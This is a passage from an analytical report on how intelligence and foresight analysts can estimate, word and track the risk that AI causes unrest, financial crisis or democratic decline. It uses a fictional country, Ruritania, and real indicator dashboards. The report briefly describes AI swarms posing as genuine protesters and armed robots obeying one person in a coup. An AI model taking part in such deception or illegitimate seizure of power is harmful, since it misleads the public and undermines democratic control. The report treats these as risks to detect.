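The figure of 0.4 points is more precise than these inputs can support. A range better reflects the uncertainty and is often enough for a decision. Suppose that a crisis would cost Ruritania $20 billion and that spending $1 billion would certainly prevent it. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of a crisis is above 5 percent (1 ÷ 20). If the plausible range is 0.5 to 3 percent, the official can decline without knowing the exact probability. If it is 1 to 30 percent, the estimate does not show whether the spending is worthwhile, and the analyst should tell the official so.

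A range can also hide a disagreement. If half of a panel estimates about 1 percent and the other half about 30 percent, the average of about 15 percent is nobody's view, and the two groups are probably assuming different things about AI. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent and the median specialist put it at 3 percent, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. It is better to report both figures with the assumption behind the difference.

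For some routes, the analyst should not give a number. The data that Goldstone and colleagues used cover 49 years and include no state whose army could fight without soldiers. An analyst could multiply the base rate for coups by three or by thirty to allow for such an army, but would have no past case to help choose between them. The same problem applies to an economy in which AI can do nearly all paid work. Comparisons with oil states or the Industrial Revolution can suggest mechanisms for these cases, but they cannot supply a rate.

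If an analyst refuses to give a probability, readers may take the missing number to mean zero, and nobody can score the forecast later. Analysts should therefore withhold numbers only for the links that lack enough evidence to support one. An analyst could estimate the chance that a given army will buy 10,000 armed robots by 2030, since budgets and contracts provide evidence, and could say that a coup would become easier if those robots obeyed one person. The analyst should not put a number on how much easier, but should say what would help to estimate it, such as tests of whether the robots refuse illegal orders.

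## Writing the intelligence or foresight assessment

Ministers usually see a few pages of judgments and rarely the calculations behind them, so vague wording can waste the analysts' work. Intelligence agencies have detailed rules for writing these pages, many of them adopted after serious mistakes. The best-documented rules are those for the US National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the American agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a question.

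### From the question to the published judgment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007) contains the main findings of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme and describes how US intelligence agencies produce these estimates. A senior official or member of Congress usually requests an estimate. An intelligence officer then writes the terms of reference, which define the questions, divide up the drafting and set a schedule.

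Definitions need particular care. The best-known finding of the 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iran was that the country had halted its "nuclear weapons program" in 2003. A footnote explains that the term covers weapon design and secret work on uranium, but not Iran's declared civilian programme. Anyone who missed the footnote might have thought Iran had stopped enriching uranium, when it was installing more centrifuges. An estimate of "AI unrest" would have to specify which systems and which protests count.

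The agencies that collected the intelligence describe its strengths and weaknesses, and the clandestine service checks that the draft does not rely on sources it no longer trusts. Public sources need checking too. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told senators about a China-run extortion operation that used an AI tool. Her written statement, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), attributes the operation only to "cyber actors". She may have said more aloud, but an analyst should check a recording before attributing the operation to China.

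One or more analysts write the first draft. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, criticises it, and representatives of the intelligence agencies then review it line by line. For the Iran estimate, an outside group also tested a different explanation of the new intelligence, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. Finally, the agency heads review and approve the text.

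When agencies must agree on every line of an assessment, they can end up with wording so weak that nobody objects to it. Recording dissent helps prevent this. In the 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, most agencies judged that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb at some point between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013, and the estimate includes its view and reason alongside the majority's view.

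The same bureau had dissented from the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which the Bush administration used to argue for war. The bureau said there was too little evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and it was right. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* reports that this dissent was in a footnote and that the agencies finished the Iraq estimate in less than three weeks; the Iran estimate took 17 months.

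A Senate inquiry into the Iraq estimate also found "layering", which means basing new judgments on earlier ones without accounting for their uncertainty. If a conclusion depends on three judgments, each 70 percent likely given the earlier ones, it has only a 34 percent chance of being right, but a writer who treats each judgment as settled will call it likely.

Government foresight reports usually do not require contributors to agree on which future is most likely, because their organisers want ministers to consider a wider range. For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), Policy Horizons Canada asked more than 500 people to rate the likelihood, timing and impact of 35 possible disruptions, including people no longer being able to tell what is true. A survey like this can cover far more subjects than an NIE, but an average rating does not show why people disagreed, and no agency has to defend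 it.

### Putting likelihood into words

American analysts have to express likelihood using seven bands set by Intelligence Community Directive 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
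|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
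| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The two scales can give different impressions of the same estimate. A 40 percent chance of mass unrest is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale.

The bottom band is a bigger problem for this subject. Goldstone and colleagues put the base rate for political instability at 1.9 percent a year. If AI doubled that risk to 3.8 percent, it would still be "remote" on both scales, and a minister who read only the verbal label would not see the change.

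Such words caused confusion long before either scale existed. In 1951 an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He reported in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed on the wording.

Publishing a scale does not solve this problem unless readers see the numbers as they read. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American terms on 924 people. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time. Putting the ranges in a table that readers had to click to open made little difference. Putting the range in brackets after each term raised the figure to 66 percent.

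Giving a probability as both a word and a number, with a range if necessary, avoids most of the problems of using either alone. The UK government prefers words because it is reasonably concerned that numbers can make a judgment look more precise than it is. But using only words can lose information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded almost 900,000 numerical forecasts from a tournament to the seven American probability bands. The forecasts became less accurate, and those of the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

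### Why confidence needs its own sentence

Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and analytic confidence is how well founded the estimate of that chance is. Suppose two analysts each put the chance of a banking crisis next year at 5 percent. One has detailed data on every large bank, while the other does not know who holds most of the debt from AI data centres. The second analyst's estimate is much more likely to change when new evidence arrives, so a minister might pay for better data before acting on that estimate.

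Under the British system, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. In 2005 the American agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, but by 2007 they had high confidence that it had halted its weapons programme in 2003.

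In the Iran estimate, the agencies also combined the two measures in one sentence. They assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some material usable in a weapon. A reader could easily think that "low confidence" cancels "probably". Directive 203 now forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence.

Likelihood and confidence are not independent, even when an assessment states them in separate sentences. In 2019, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, gave the example of judging with low confidence that an invasion is "almost certainly" coming tomorrow, which makes no sense. If the evidence is that poor, the analyst should not be almost certain. When evidence about a rare event is weak, the estimate should stay near the base rate, which may be 2 percent, rather than near 50 percent.

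The same researchers complained that agencies defined the levels differently and seemed to choose "moderate" by default. A rating is therefore of little use unless the assessment explains the reasons for it.

### Rewriting a vague warning

Consider the warning "Advanced AI could cause serious unrest in vulnerable countries in the coming years". It would be true if unrest never happened, because "could" excludes nothing. Using the invented figures for Ruritania's call-centre workers, and a 5 percent chance of mass unrest without large AI layoffs, an analyst could write this instead:

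> Mass unrest in Ruritania is very unlikely (about 7 percent) between January 2027 and December 2029. Mass unrest means at least 100,000 people protesting in the capital on five days within one month. Without large AI layoffs, the chance would be about 5 percent. Confidence in this judgment is low. Payroll records show how many jobs call centres have cut, but there is little evidence about whom dismissed workers would blame or how pensioners would react to a pension cut. The judgment mainly assumes that the government can still borrow. If it could not, large layoffs would almost certainly lead to a pension cut, and the chance of mass unrest would rise to about 12 percent. The estimate would also rise, to about 10 percent, if call centres dismissed more than 80,000 people, and it would fall to 5 percent if they kept most of their staff.

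The analyst gives large layoffs a 40 percent chance, so the overall estimate is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 5) = 7 percent. Readers can now disagree with a particular number, and the official can see that AI accounts for only about 2 of the 7 percentage points.

The new version is also less alarming, so it may be harder to get a minister's attention with it. Directive 203 tells analysts to explain what a judgment means for the reader as well as how likely it is. Here the analyst could add that arranging credit early would make the assumption the estimate most depends on more likely to hold.

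### Do the techniques for challenging a draft work?

In a key-assumptions check, analysts list what must be true for their judgment to hold, then ask why they believe each item and what would follow if it were wrong. Such a check might have helped before Iran's revolution. In *Iran*, Norvell DeAtkine, a former US Army intelligence officer, recalls working on the August 1978 assessment that "Iran is not in a revolutionary or even pre-revolutionary stage". The shah left the country the following January.

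In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis traces part of the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution to analysts' belief that the shah would use force if the protests became truly dangerous. They therefore took his restraint as a sign that the protests were not dangerous. An analyst today might similarly assume that any government would support workers if AI layoffs became serious, and then treat a lack of support as evidence that the layoffs were not serious.

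Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is designed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it.

This method can go wrong when one explanation was much more likely from the start. Suppose thousands of accounts suddenly call for protests in Ruritania, and analysts want to know whether the accounts belong to real people or to an AI swarm. In the past, 90 percent of such waves were genuine. Most of the accounts are new, which is true of 80 percent of swarms but only 20 percent of genuine waves. An ACH table would count the new accounts against a genuine wave and so favour the swarm. But the chance of a swarm is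 only:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.2)] = 31 percent

ACH did not improve accuracy in an experiment with intelligence analysts. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use ACH or to work without it. The analysts had to judge which of several groups a person belonged to, given how common each group was and what traits its members had. Those using ACH did not follow all of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. They were also less likely to take into account how common each group was, which is the weakness in the Ruritanian example.

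*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) used data from the same experiment and found that the ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61 percent.

The two papers analyse the same experiment, so they should not count as two independent failures. The task was also artificial, with a known right answer and no colleagues to argue with. Other tests of ACH have had slightly more favourable results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. An ACH table may still be useful as a record that colleagues can check, but it is a poor way to arrive at a probability.

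A red team is a group assigned to attack a judgment or argue for a different one. The most famous example is Team B, a panel of outsiders who wrote a rival to the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces in 1976. *Breaking the ONE* (2022) notes that most scholars regard the exercise as an attempt to appease opponents of arms control, who wanted a more alarming estimate. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way to detect submarines but suggested that it might have done so anyway, an argument that no finding could have counted against.

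The outside group that tested the Iran estimate is a more encouraging example of red teaming, but neither case is a controlled test. A red team is more likely to help if its members start with different views and have to say what evidence would prove them wrong. For an assessment of AI and jobs, the team might include an economist who doubts that AI will displace many workers and an engineer who expects it to do so soon.

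### The 2026 threat assessment and the Stimson list

The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in March 2026, covers threats to the United States "primarily during the next year". Its AI section is about competition with China, advanced chips, the use of AI in war, and the need for people to stay in control of AI.

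That section does not discuss job losses, a fall in AI investment or unrest. It also does not use the official terms for likelihood or state confidence levels, although other parts of the assessment often use words such as "probably". One sentence predicts that AI's impact on all industries will grow in the coming years, which would be hard to prove wrong.

Defense One reports that the assessment and the Senate hearing on it barely mentioned AI's role in disinformation, election interference and the spread of autocracy. The 2024 assessment had warned that governments were likely to use generative AI to repress critics abroad. Defense One also notes that the Trump administration has dismantled American efforts against misinformation. That is consistent with politics having shaped the omission, but does not prove it, because the agencies may have had other priorities. Classified reports may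 also cover what the public one leaves out.

The Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks* covers more of the causal pathways. Former National Intelligence Council forecasters write the list each year for the think tank. For 2026, they warn that AI could make many jobs obsolete, that an investment bubble could burst, and that AI could contribute to social disorder and the decline of democracy. They also discuss a "Gen Z rebellion", citing youth-led protests that brought down governments in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar, and count AI's threat to jobs among young people's problems.

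The list names connections better than it tests them. It mentions AI alongside youth unrest, but none of its evidence shows that AI contributed to those protests. One passage cites experts who doubt that AI can handle complex tasks. That doubt is harder to justify given what AI agents can now do, but the warning about a bubble does not depend on it.

The assessment gives each of its ten risks a probability but has a single confidence rating, "medium to high", for all of them. That rating is too broad to be useful. For example, the evidence that falling AI shares would slow the economy is much better than the evidence that AI job losses would cause unrest, so those two judgments need different confidence ratings.

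### Domestic and slow routes

Each format suits some routes better than others:

| Format | Usual period | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate | Depends on the question (ten years for Iran) | Instability that begins inside the United States |
| Annual Threat Assessment | Mainly the next year | Slow changes, and economic or political risks at home |
| Stimson list | The coming year | Slow changes, long outages and AI-assisted coups |
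| Government foresight report | Often a decade or more | Sudden triggers, and how likely each future is |

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that National Intelligence Estimates focus on foreign developments. There are good reasons to keep spy agencies out of domestic politics. But many of the leading AI companies, much of their debt and the presidency that Forethought's researchers worry about are in the United States. American intelligence agencies could therefore write an estimate of AI and unrest in a foreign country more easily than one about their own.

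Other bodies fill parts of the gap. The Federal Reserve studies threats to American banks, and Britain's National Risk Register covers domestic emergencies such as cyberattacks and power cuts. But they tend to divide the subject by department. In Ruritania's debt spiral, one office would study the layoffs, another the government's debt and a third the fake recording, and perhaps nobody would notice that the three together could lead pensioners to protest.

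Slow routes are easy to miss because their risk in any one year is small. A crisis with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 10 percent chance of happening within ten years and a 26 percent chance within thirty. An annual report might leave it out every time, and each omission would look reasonable. Gradual disempowerment is even easier to miss because it may never produce a crisis. One remedy is to publish a longer-term assessment every few years and require its writers to explain what has changed since the last one.

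### Political pressure

In early 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. A yes would have strengthened the legal case for deporting the gang's members under a wartime law from 1798. The council concluded that the government was not directing the gang. The FBI partly dissented, relying on interviews with detained migrants, but most other agencies thought the migrants had reasons to lie.

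CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* uses leaked emails to describe what followed. Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, told the council to "rethink" its assessment, and later wrote that it needed changes "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. The final version kept the main conclusion. Curlee (2026), who had passed on the original request as a White House official, writes in *What They Want to Hear* that Gabbard then removed the council's acting chair. Gabbard's office called the press account of the emails fabricated and accused the chair of politicising intelligence.

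Asking analysts to look again is normal, as CSIS points out, and there were new interviews to consider. The request becomes dangerous when the official also tells analysts what answer to reach.

Rules on objectivity give only limited protection, because leaders can also invoke them against analysts. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports for failing to meet analytic standards. Curlee writes that the director gave no evidence of these failings, and she sees the retractions as part of a campaign to intimidate analysts. She proposes that Congress require a written reason for every retraction and make sure that dissents are preserved. She also wants the official who handles complaints about bias to report directly to Congress instead of to the office that may be pressuring analysts.

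Officials can also influence an assessment through their choice of questions, which leaves much less evidence. A government that has staked its economic policy on AI might ask its analysts every year how to stay ahead of China but never ask what would happen if AI displaced workers at home. The analysts could answer every question honestly and still never examine how job losses might lead to instability. Publishing the questions officials asked and letting analysts propose their own would make such gaps easier to see.

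The power route would be the hardest to assess honestly. Analysts might have to estimate the chance that their own president would use AI to stay in office illegally, and the president can dismiss the director who has to approve the estimate. A legislature, a court or an independent research group would be better placed to make that estimate, but none would have the same access to secret information about what the government was buying.

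## Choosing warning signs and checking the assessment against events

An assessment starts to go out of date as soon as ministers receive it. Analysts therefore choose indicators, which are observable signs that a route has become more or less likely, and decide in advance how each one would change their estimate. American intelligence services did this during the Cold War, and *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972) has a chapter on indicator lists. The CIA covers the method in *A Tradecraft Primer* as "Indicators or Signposts of Change".

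There is little evidence that structured techniques make forecasts more accurate. When RAND reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications, those that used these techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, but that does not mean they were right more often.

### What makes a good indicator

If the Ruritanian official watches for "growing anger about AI", it isn't clear which link this sign belongs to or how much anger would matter. *Developing Indicators*, a Center for Theory of Change guide for people who run social programmes, recommends specifying a population, a target, a threshold and a timeline. The official could ask whether, by December 2027, at least 40 percent of the call-centre staff dismissed since that January name the government as the main cause of their job loss. This tests the labour route's fourth link, which so far is only a guess.

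An indicator also has to appear early enough to act on. If Ruritania needs four months to arrange a credit line, a sign that appears two weeks before lenders refuse to lend is too late for that purpose, although it might still help the police prepare for protests.

A warning sign should also help separate rival explanations. A fall in call-centre jobs could come from AI or from an ordinary recession, but a gap between clients that adopted AI and similar clients that did not would point more clearly to AI. Companies' own explanations are less reliable, since a firm in trouble may prefer to say that it is modernising. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 American layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers typically lay off more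 than 1.5 million people a month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the total with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. This comparison helps in judging total employment but not grievance, because few people laid off from jobs such as design move into trades such as electrical work.

Finally, analysts need to choose a measure and set its threshold before they see the data. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also reports that US unemployment fell to 4 percent that month. An analyst who had not chosen a measure beforehand could cite that month as evidence for or against the labour route.

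The table gives possible indicators for each route. The thresholds are illustrative, and an analyst would adjust them to the country.

| Route | Early sign | Late sign | Sign that the route is weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Employers that adopt AI cut junior staff 10 percent more than similar employers do | Dismissed workers are twice as common in protest crowds as in the city | Most dismissed workers regain their old pay within six months |
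| Finance | AI firms pay 3 points more to borrow than other firms with the same credit rating | Banks cut lending to firms unrelated to AI for two quarters | AI firms pay for a year's investment out of their own revenue |
| Disruption | Half the large banks depend on one AI supplier and have no tested backup | Heavy withdrawals continue two days after service returns | Banks run for a full day on their backups in a drill |
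| Information | Belief in a false claim about the vote count doubles in a week | Crowds that cite the claim surround counting centres | Belief falls after a correction, and the loser concedes |
| Power | An army buys armed robots that obey one person | Security forces carry out an order that a court has forbidden | Outside testers confirm that the robots refuse illegal orders |

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

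Even an accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose crises occur in 2 percent of country-years, and an indicator gives a warning before 80 percent of crises but also in 10 percent of the years that no crisis follows. In 10,000 country-years there would be 200 crises, and the indicator would give warning of 160 of them. It would also give 980 false alarms in the other 9,800 years. The share of warnings that precede a crisis is therefore:

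160 ÷ (160 + 980) = 14 percent

The warning is still useful, because it raises the estimated risk from 2 percent to 14 percent. Only 40 of the 8,860 readings without a warning precede a crisis, so the absence of a warning lowers the estimated risk to about 0.5 percent. A 14 percent risk could justify arranging a credit line, but not declaring a state of emergency.

A second indicator with the same error rates can make warnings much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would then give a warning before 128 crises (160 × 0.8) and in only 98 quiet years (980 × 0.1), so 57 percent of the double warnings would be right. However, waiting for both indicators would mean missing 72 crises instead of 40.

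Indicators of the same route are rarely so independent. In a recession, payrolls and job advertisements fall together, whether or not AI has anything to do with it. Suppose that, whenever the first indicator gives a false alarm, the second does so 60 percent of the time, and that it confirms 90 percent of the correct warnings:

| When the analyst warns | Crises caught, out of 200 | False alarms | Warnings that precede a crisis |
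|---|---|---|---|
| First indicator signals | 160 | 980 | 14 percent |
| Both signal, independent errors | 128 | 98 | 57 percent |
| Both signal, related errors | 144 | 588 | 20 percent |
| Either signals, independent errors | 192 | 1,862 | 9 percent |

An analyst who treated the related indicators as independent would report a risk of 57 percent when the true risk was 20 percent. The best pairs of indicators come from different kinds of evidence, such as payroll records and interviews with protesters.

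Real models face the same problem, which is why only about 7 percent of the highest-risk country-years in Goldstone and colleagues' test became unstable.

### What trackers of AI and jobs can detect

California's AI-Unemployment Tracker counts new claims for unemployment benefits each month and sorts them by how exposed each claimant's last occupation was to AI. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues tested it on six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs (*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, 2026). Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58 percent of the affected staff filed within ten weeks. The tracker can therefore detect large layoffs in exposed occupations. But the test did not measure false alarms, and claims would probably have jumped in the same way if the companies had cut those jobs because they were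 short of money.

The tracker's history suggests that false alarms are a problem. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claimants' average exposure to AI began to rise several months before the release of ChatGPT. Across California, monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. Hyman and colleagues think the 2023 rise probably reflected broader changes after the pandemic, such as technology companies reversing their rapid hiring. They find it harder to explain without AI why there were still about 16,000 claims in May 2026.

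Small choices in how an indicator is calculated can also change whether it appears to rise or fall. In the September 2026 update to Hyman and colleagues' *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, seasonally adjusted claims from highly exposed occupations rose modestly from the month before, but the three-month average fell by 4.4 percent on one measure of exposure and 9.1 percent on the other.

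The tracker misses young people who never get a first job, since they usually cannot claim benefits. This gap is serious because Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries dashboard partly fills the gap by tracking payroll employment by experience and exposure to AI. The lab offers parts of the dashboard as a "leading indicator" for the wider economy, but nobody can test that until it is clear whether wider job losses follow. TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge* adds that the dashboard shows correlation rather than causation and does not represent the whole American labour market.

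Private companies also publish trackers. According to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in job advertisements between the occupations most and least exposed to AI narrowed from 40 percent in July to 29 percent in September. Because this measure can change so much in two months, a warning threshold should be based on several months of data. Revelio compares its results with published research, which can show that they agree with other studies but not that they predict later events.

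The California tracker and the Canaries study are also less independent than they look, because both use exposure scores that OpenAI and academic researchers published in 2024. A mistake in those scores could make both inaccurate.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* addresses a different question, whether AI is causing explosive economic growth, and has unusually clear thresholds. For each of 12 series, such as productivity growth and electricity generation, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate what would be normal. A reading above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above the 95th counts as strong evidence. In July 2026, six series were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence.

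Chance alone would put two or three of the 12 series above the 80th percentile, and several overlap, including three about software or computing equipment. The lab also deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both "strong" series were rising long before ChatGPT: capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Even decisive evidence would not be a warning of instability, since fast growth might bring either mass unemployment or more money to support the unemployed.

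### Financial dashboards and the AI Anxiety Index

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) tracks four vulnerabilities: high asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, debt within the financial sector, and funding that investors could withdraw quickly. This follows Bernanke's advice to watch weaknesses rather than try to predict triggers. The report does not give a probability of crisis, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

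The report also includes a survey of market contacts, which attracts more headlines. *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, reports that 87 percent of respondents to the autumn survey named AI as a risk, up from 50 percent in May. According to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, the spring survey had 20 respondents and does not represent the Fed's own view. The autumn percentages would fit a panel of 23. If so, the number of people naming AI rose from 10 to 20. The respondents also read the same news, so their agreement is weak evidence. The report's lending data are more useful. Companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, five times the total for all of 2023.

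Researchers have tested some financial indicators against past crises, which they have not done for the AI trackers. *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), by Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, examined 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. When both credit and asset prices had grown rapidly over three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three years was about 40 percent, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. But most of those booms involved ordinary lending to companies and households, so the result may not apply to a boom in data centres.

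The AI Anxiety Index from The Digital Economist is meant to show where AI job losses could provoke a political backlash. It gives each country a score:

score = 0.30 × exposure + 0.40 × fear + 0.30 × (100 − trust)

Exposure comes from the ILO's estimates of which tasks AI could affect, and fear and trust come from polls by Ipsos and Edelman. The United States and Britain score near the top of the ten countries, and China scores far below the rest. The Digital Economist warns that people in China may not answer questions about trust freely. If a country's true trust were 50 and its reported trust 80, its score would be 9 points too low. That error is more than half the gap of about 15 points between the Western and Asian averages.

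Nobody has validated the index. The brief does not compare past scores with later unrest and calls its results "directional rather than definitive". Such a test would need many more countries, because at a base rate of 2 percent per country per year, ten countries would have only about one crisis every five years. Fear and trust may also not be independent signals, since someone in a gloomy mood may answer both polls pessimistically.

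### Updating the estimate and scoring it

Recall that the Ruritanian assessment put the chance of mass unrest at 7 percent, based on a 40 percent chance of large layoffs. Suppose an indicator that is three times as likely to appear when large layoffs are coming now appears. The odds of layoffs rise from 2:3 to 6:3, or 67 percent, and the chance of unrest becomes:

(0.67 × 10) + (0.33 × 5) = 8.3 percent

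A strong sign about the first link therefore moves the final estimate by little more than one point. Analysts can easily overreact to a headline about job cuts and move it much further.

Estimates should also fall as time passes without the event. If the risk is the same each year and the event doesn't occur in the first, a 7 percent risk over three years becomes about 4.7 percent over the remaining two. The Compact Institute's *Causal Power* proposes linking each claim in a causal model to a measurable proxy and a forecasting question, so that analysts can see which parts of the model new evidence supports.

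The analyst has to keep every dated version of the assessment, with the reasons for each change, so that reviewers can judge it fairly. Reviewers can score forecasts about the early links within months, but they can judge forecasts of rare outcomes only by pooling many assessments. They should also check whether the forecasts were more accurate than repeating the base rate every year.

A warning that leads governments to prevent a crisis can look like a false alarm. Suppose that governments act on every warning from the first indicator in the earlier example and prevent half of the 160 crises it detects. Only 80 of its 1,140 warnings, or 7 percent instead of 14 percent, would then be followed by a crisis, even though the indicator is as good as before.

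But analysts can also use "our warning prevented it" to excuse a bad forecast. To guard against this, they can forecast in advance what will happen if the government acts and what will happen if it does not, and say which link in the causal chain the action should break. If Ruritania arranges its credit line, reviewers can then check whether lenders became calmer.

Comparing places that acted on a warning with places that did less can also help show whether the warning was exaggerated. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might misread the new year's date. Italy did much less than the United States and had few serious failures. This is evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but not proof, because Italy also used foreign software that others had already repaired.

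### Three forecasts in hindsight

The American assessment of August 1978 that Iran was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" stage was wrong. It included no statement of uncertainty, although protests had been spreading for months. Later critics have reported the assessment accurately. On 28 September, the Defense Intelligence Agency still expected the shah to remain actively in power for the next ten years.

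A better indicator might have helped analysts, who expected the shah to crush any serious threat. They could have agreed beforehand that protests continuing to grow after a crackdown would count against that belief. The shah imposed martial law on 8 September, and troops killed dozens of protesters in Tehran that day. Strikes then spread, and in October oil workers joined them and cut production sharply. Analysts would have seen this sign about three months before the shah left the country. It might not have saved him, but it would have given Washington time to prepare for his fall.

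The best-known forecast about automation has been widely misreported. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They meant that computers might become technically able to do the work, and they said explicitly that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. Many articles nevertheless reported the figure as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would be lost. American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2026 than in 2013, which refutes that prediction but doesn't refute Frey and Osborne's estimate of what computers might become able to do.

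Frey and Osborne gave heavy truck drivers a 79 percent probability of automation and developers of software applications about 4 percent. Hyman and colleagues now use software developers as an example of high exposure to AI and heavy truck drivers as an example of low exposure. The newer measure covers only language models, whereas Frey and Osborne also considered robots. Even so, their paper seems to have badly underestimated how soon computers would be able to write software. Arguments about its 47 percent headline figure have drawn attention away from this more instructive error.

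Some commentators expected deepfakes to swing results in the 2024 elections, while others said only that they could, a claim no election result could refute. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* used a survey of experts to rank misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, but it did not forecast that a deepfake would decide an election.

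Little evidence supports the stronger prediction. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. They found no deceptive intent in half, and concluded that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Even in Romania, no one has shown that AI-made content changed the result.

Prevention may explain part of this. In February 2024 American regulators declared robocalls with AI-generated voices illegal, and 20 technology companies promised to combat deceptive election content. But anyone could still download tools for making fakes, so these measures probably don't explain most of it. Forecasters probably erred by treating the falling cost of fakes as a sign that they would change votes. They could have tested that link before the elections by measuring how many voters saw a fake,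 believed it and changed their minds.
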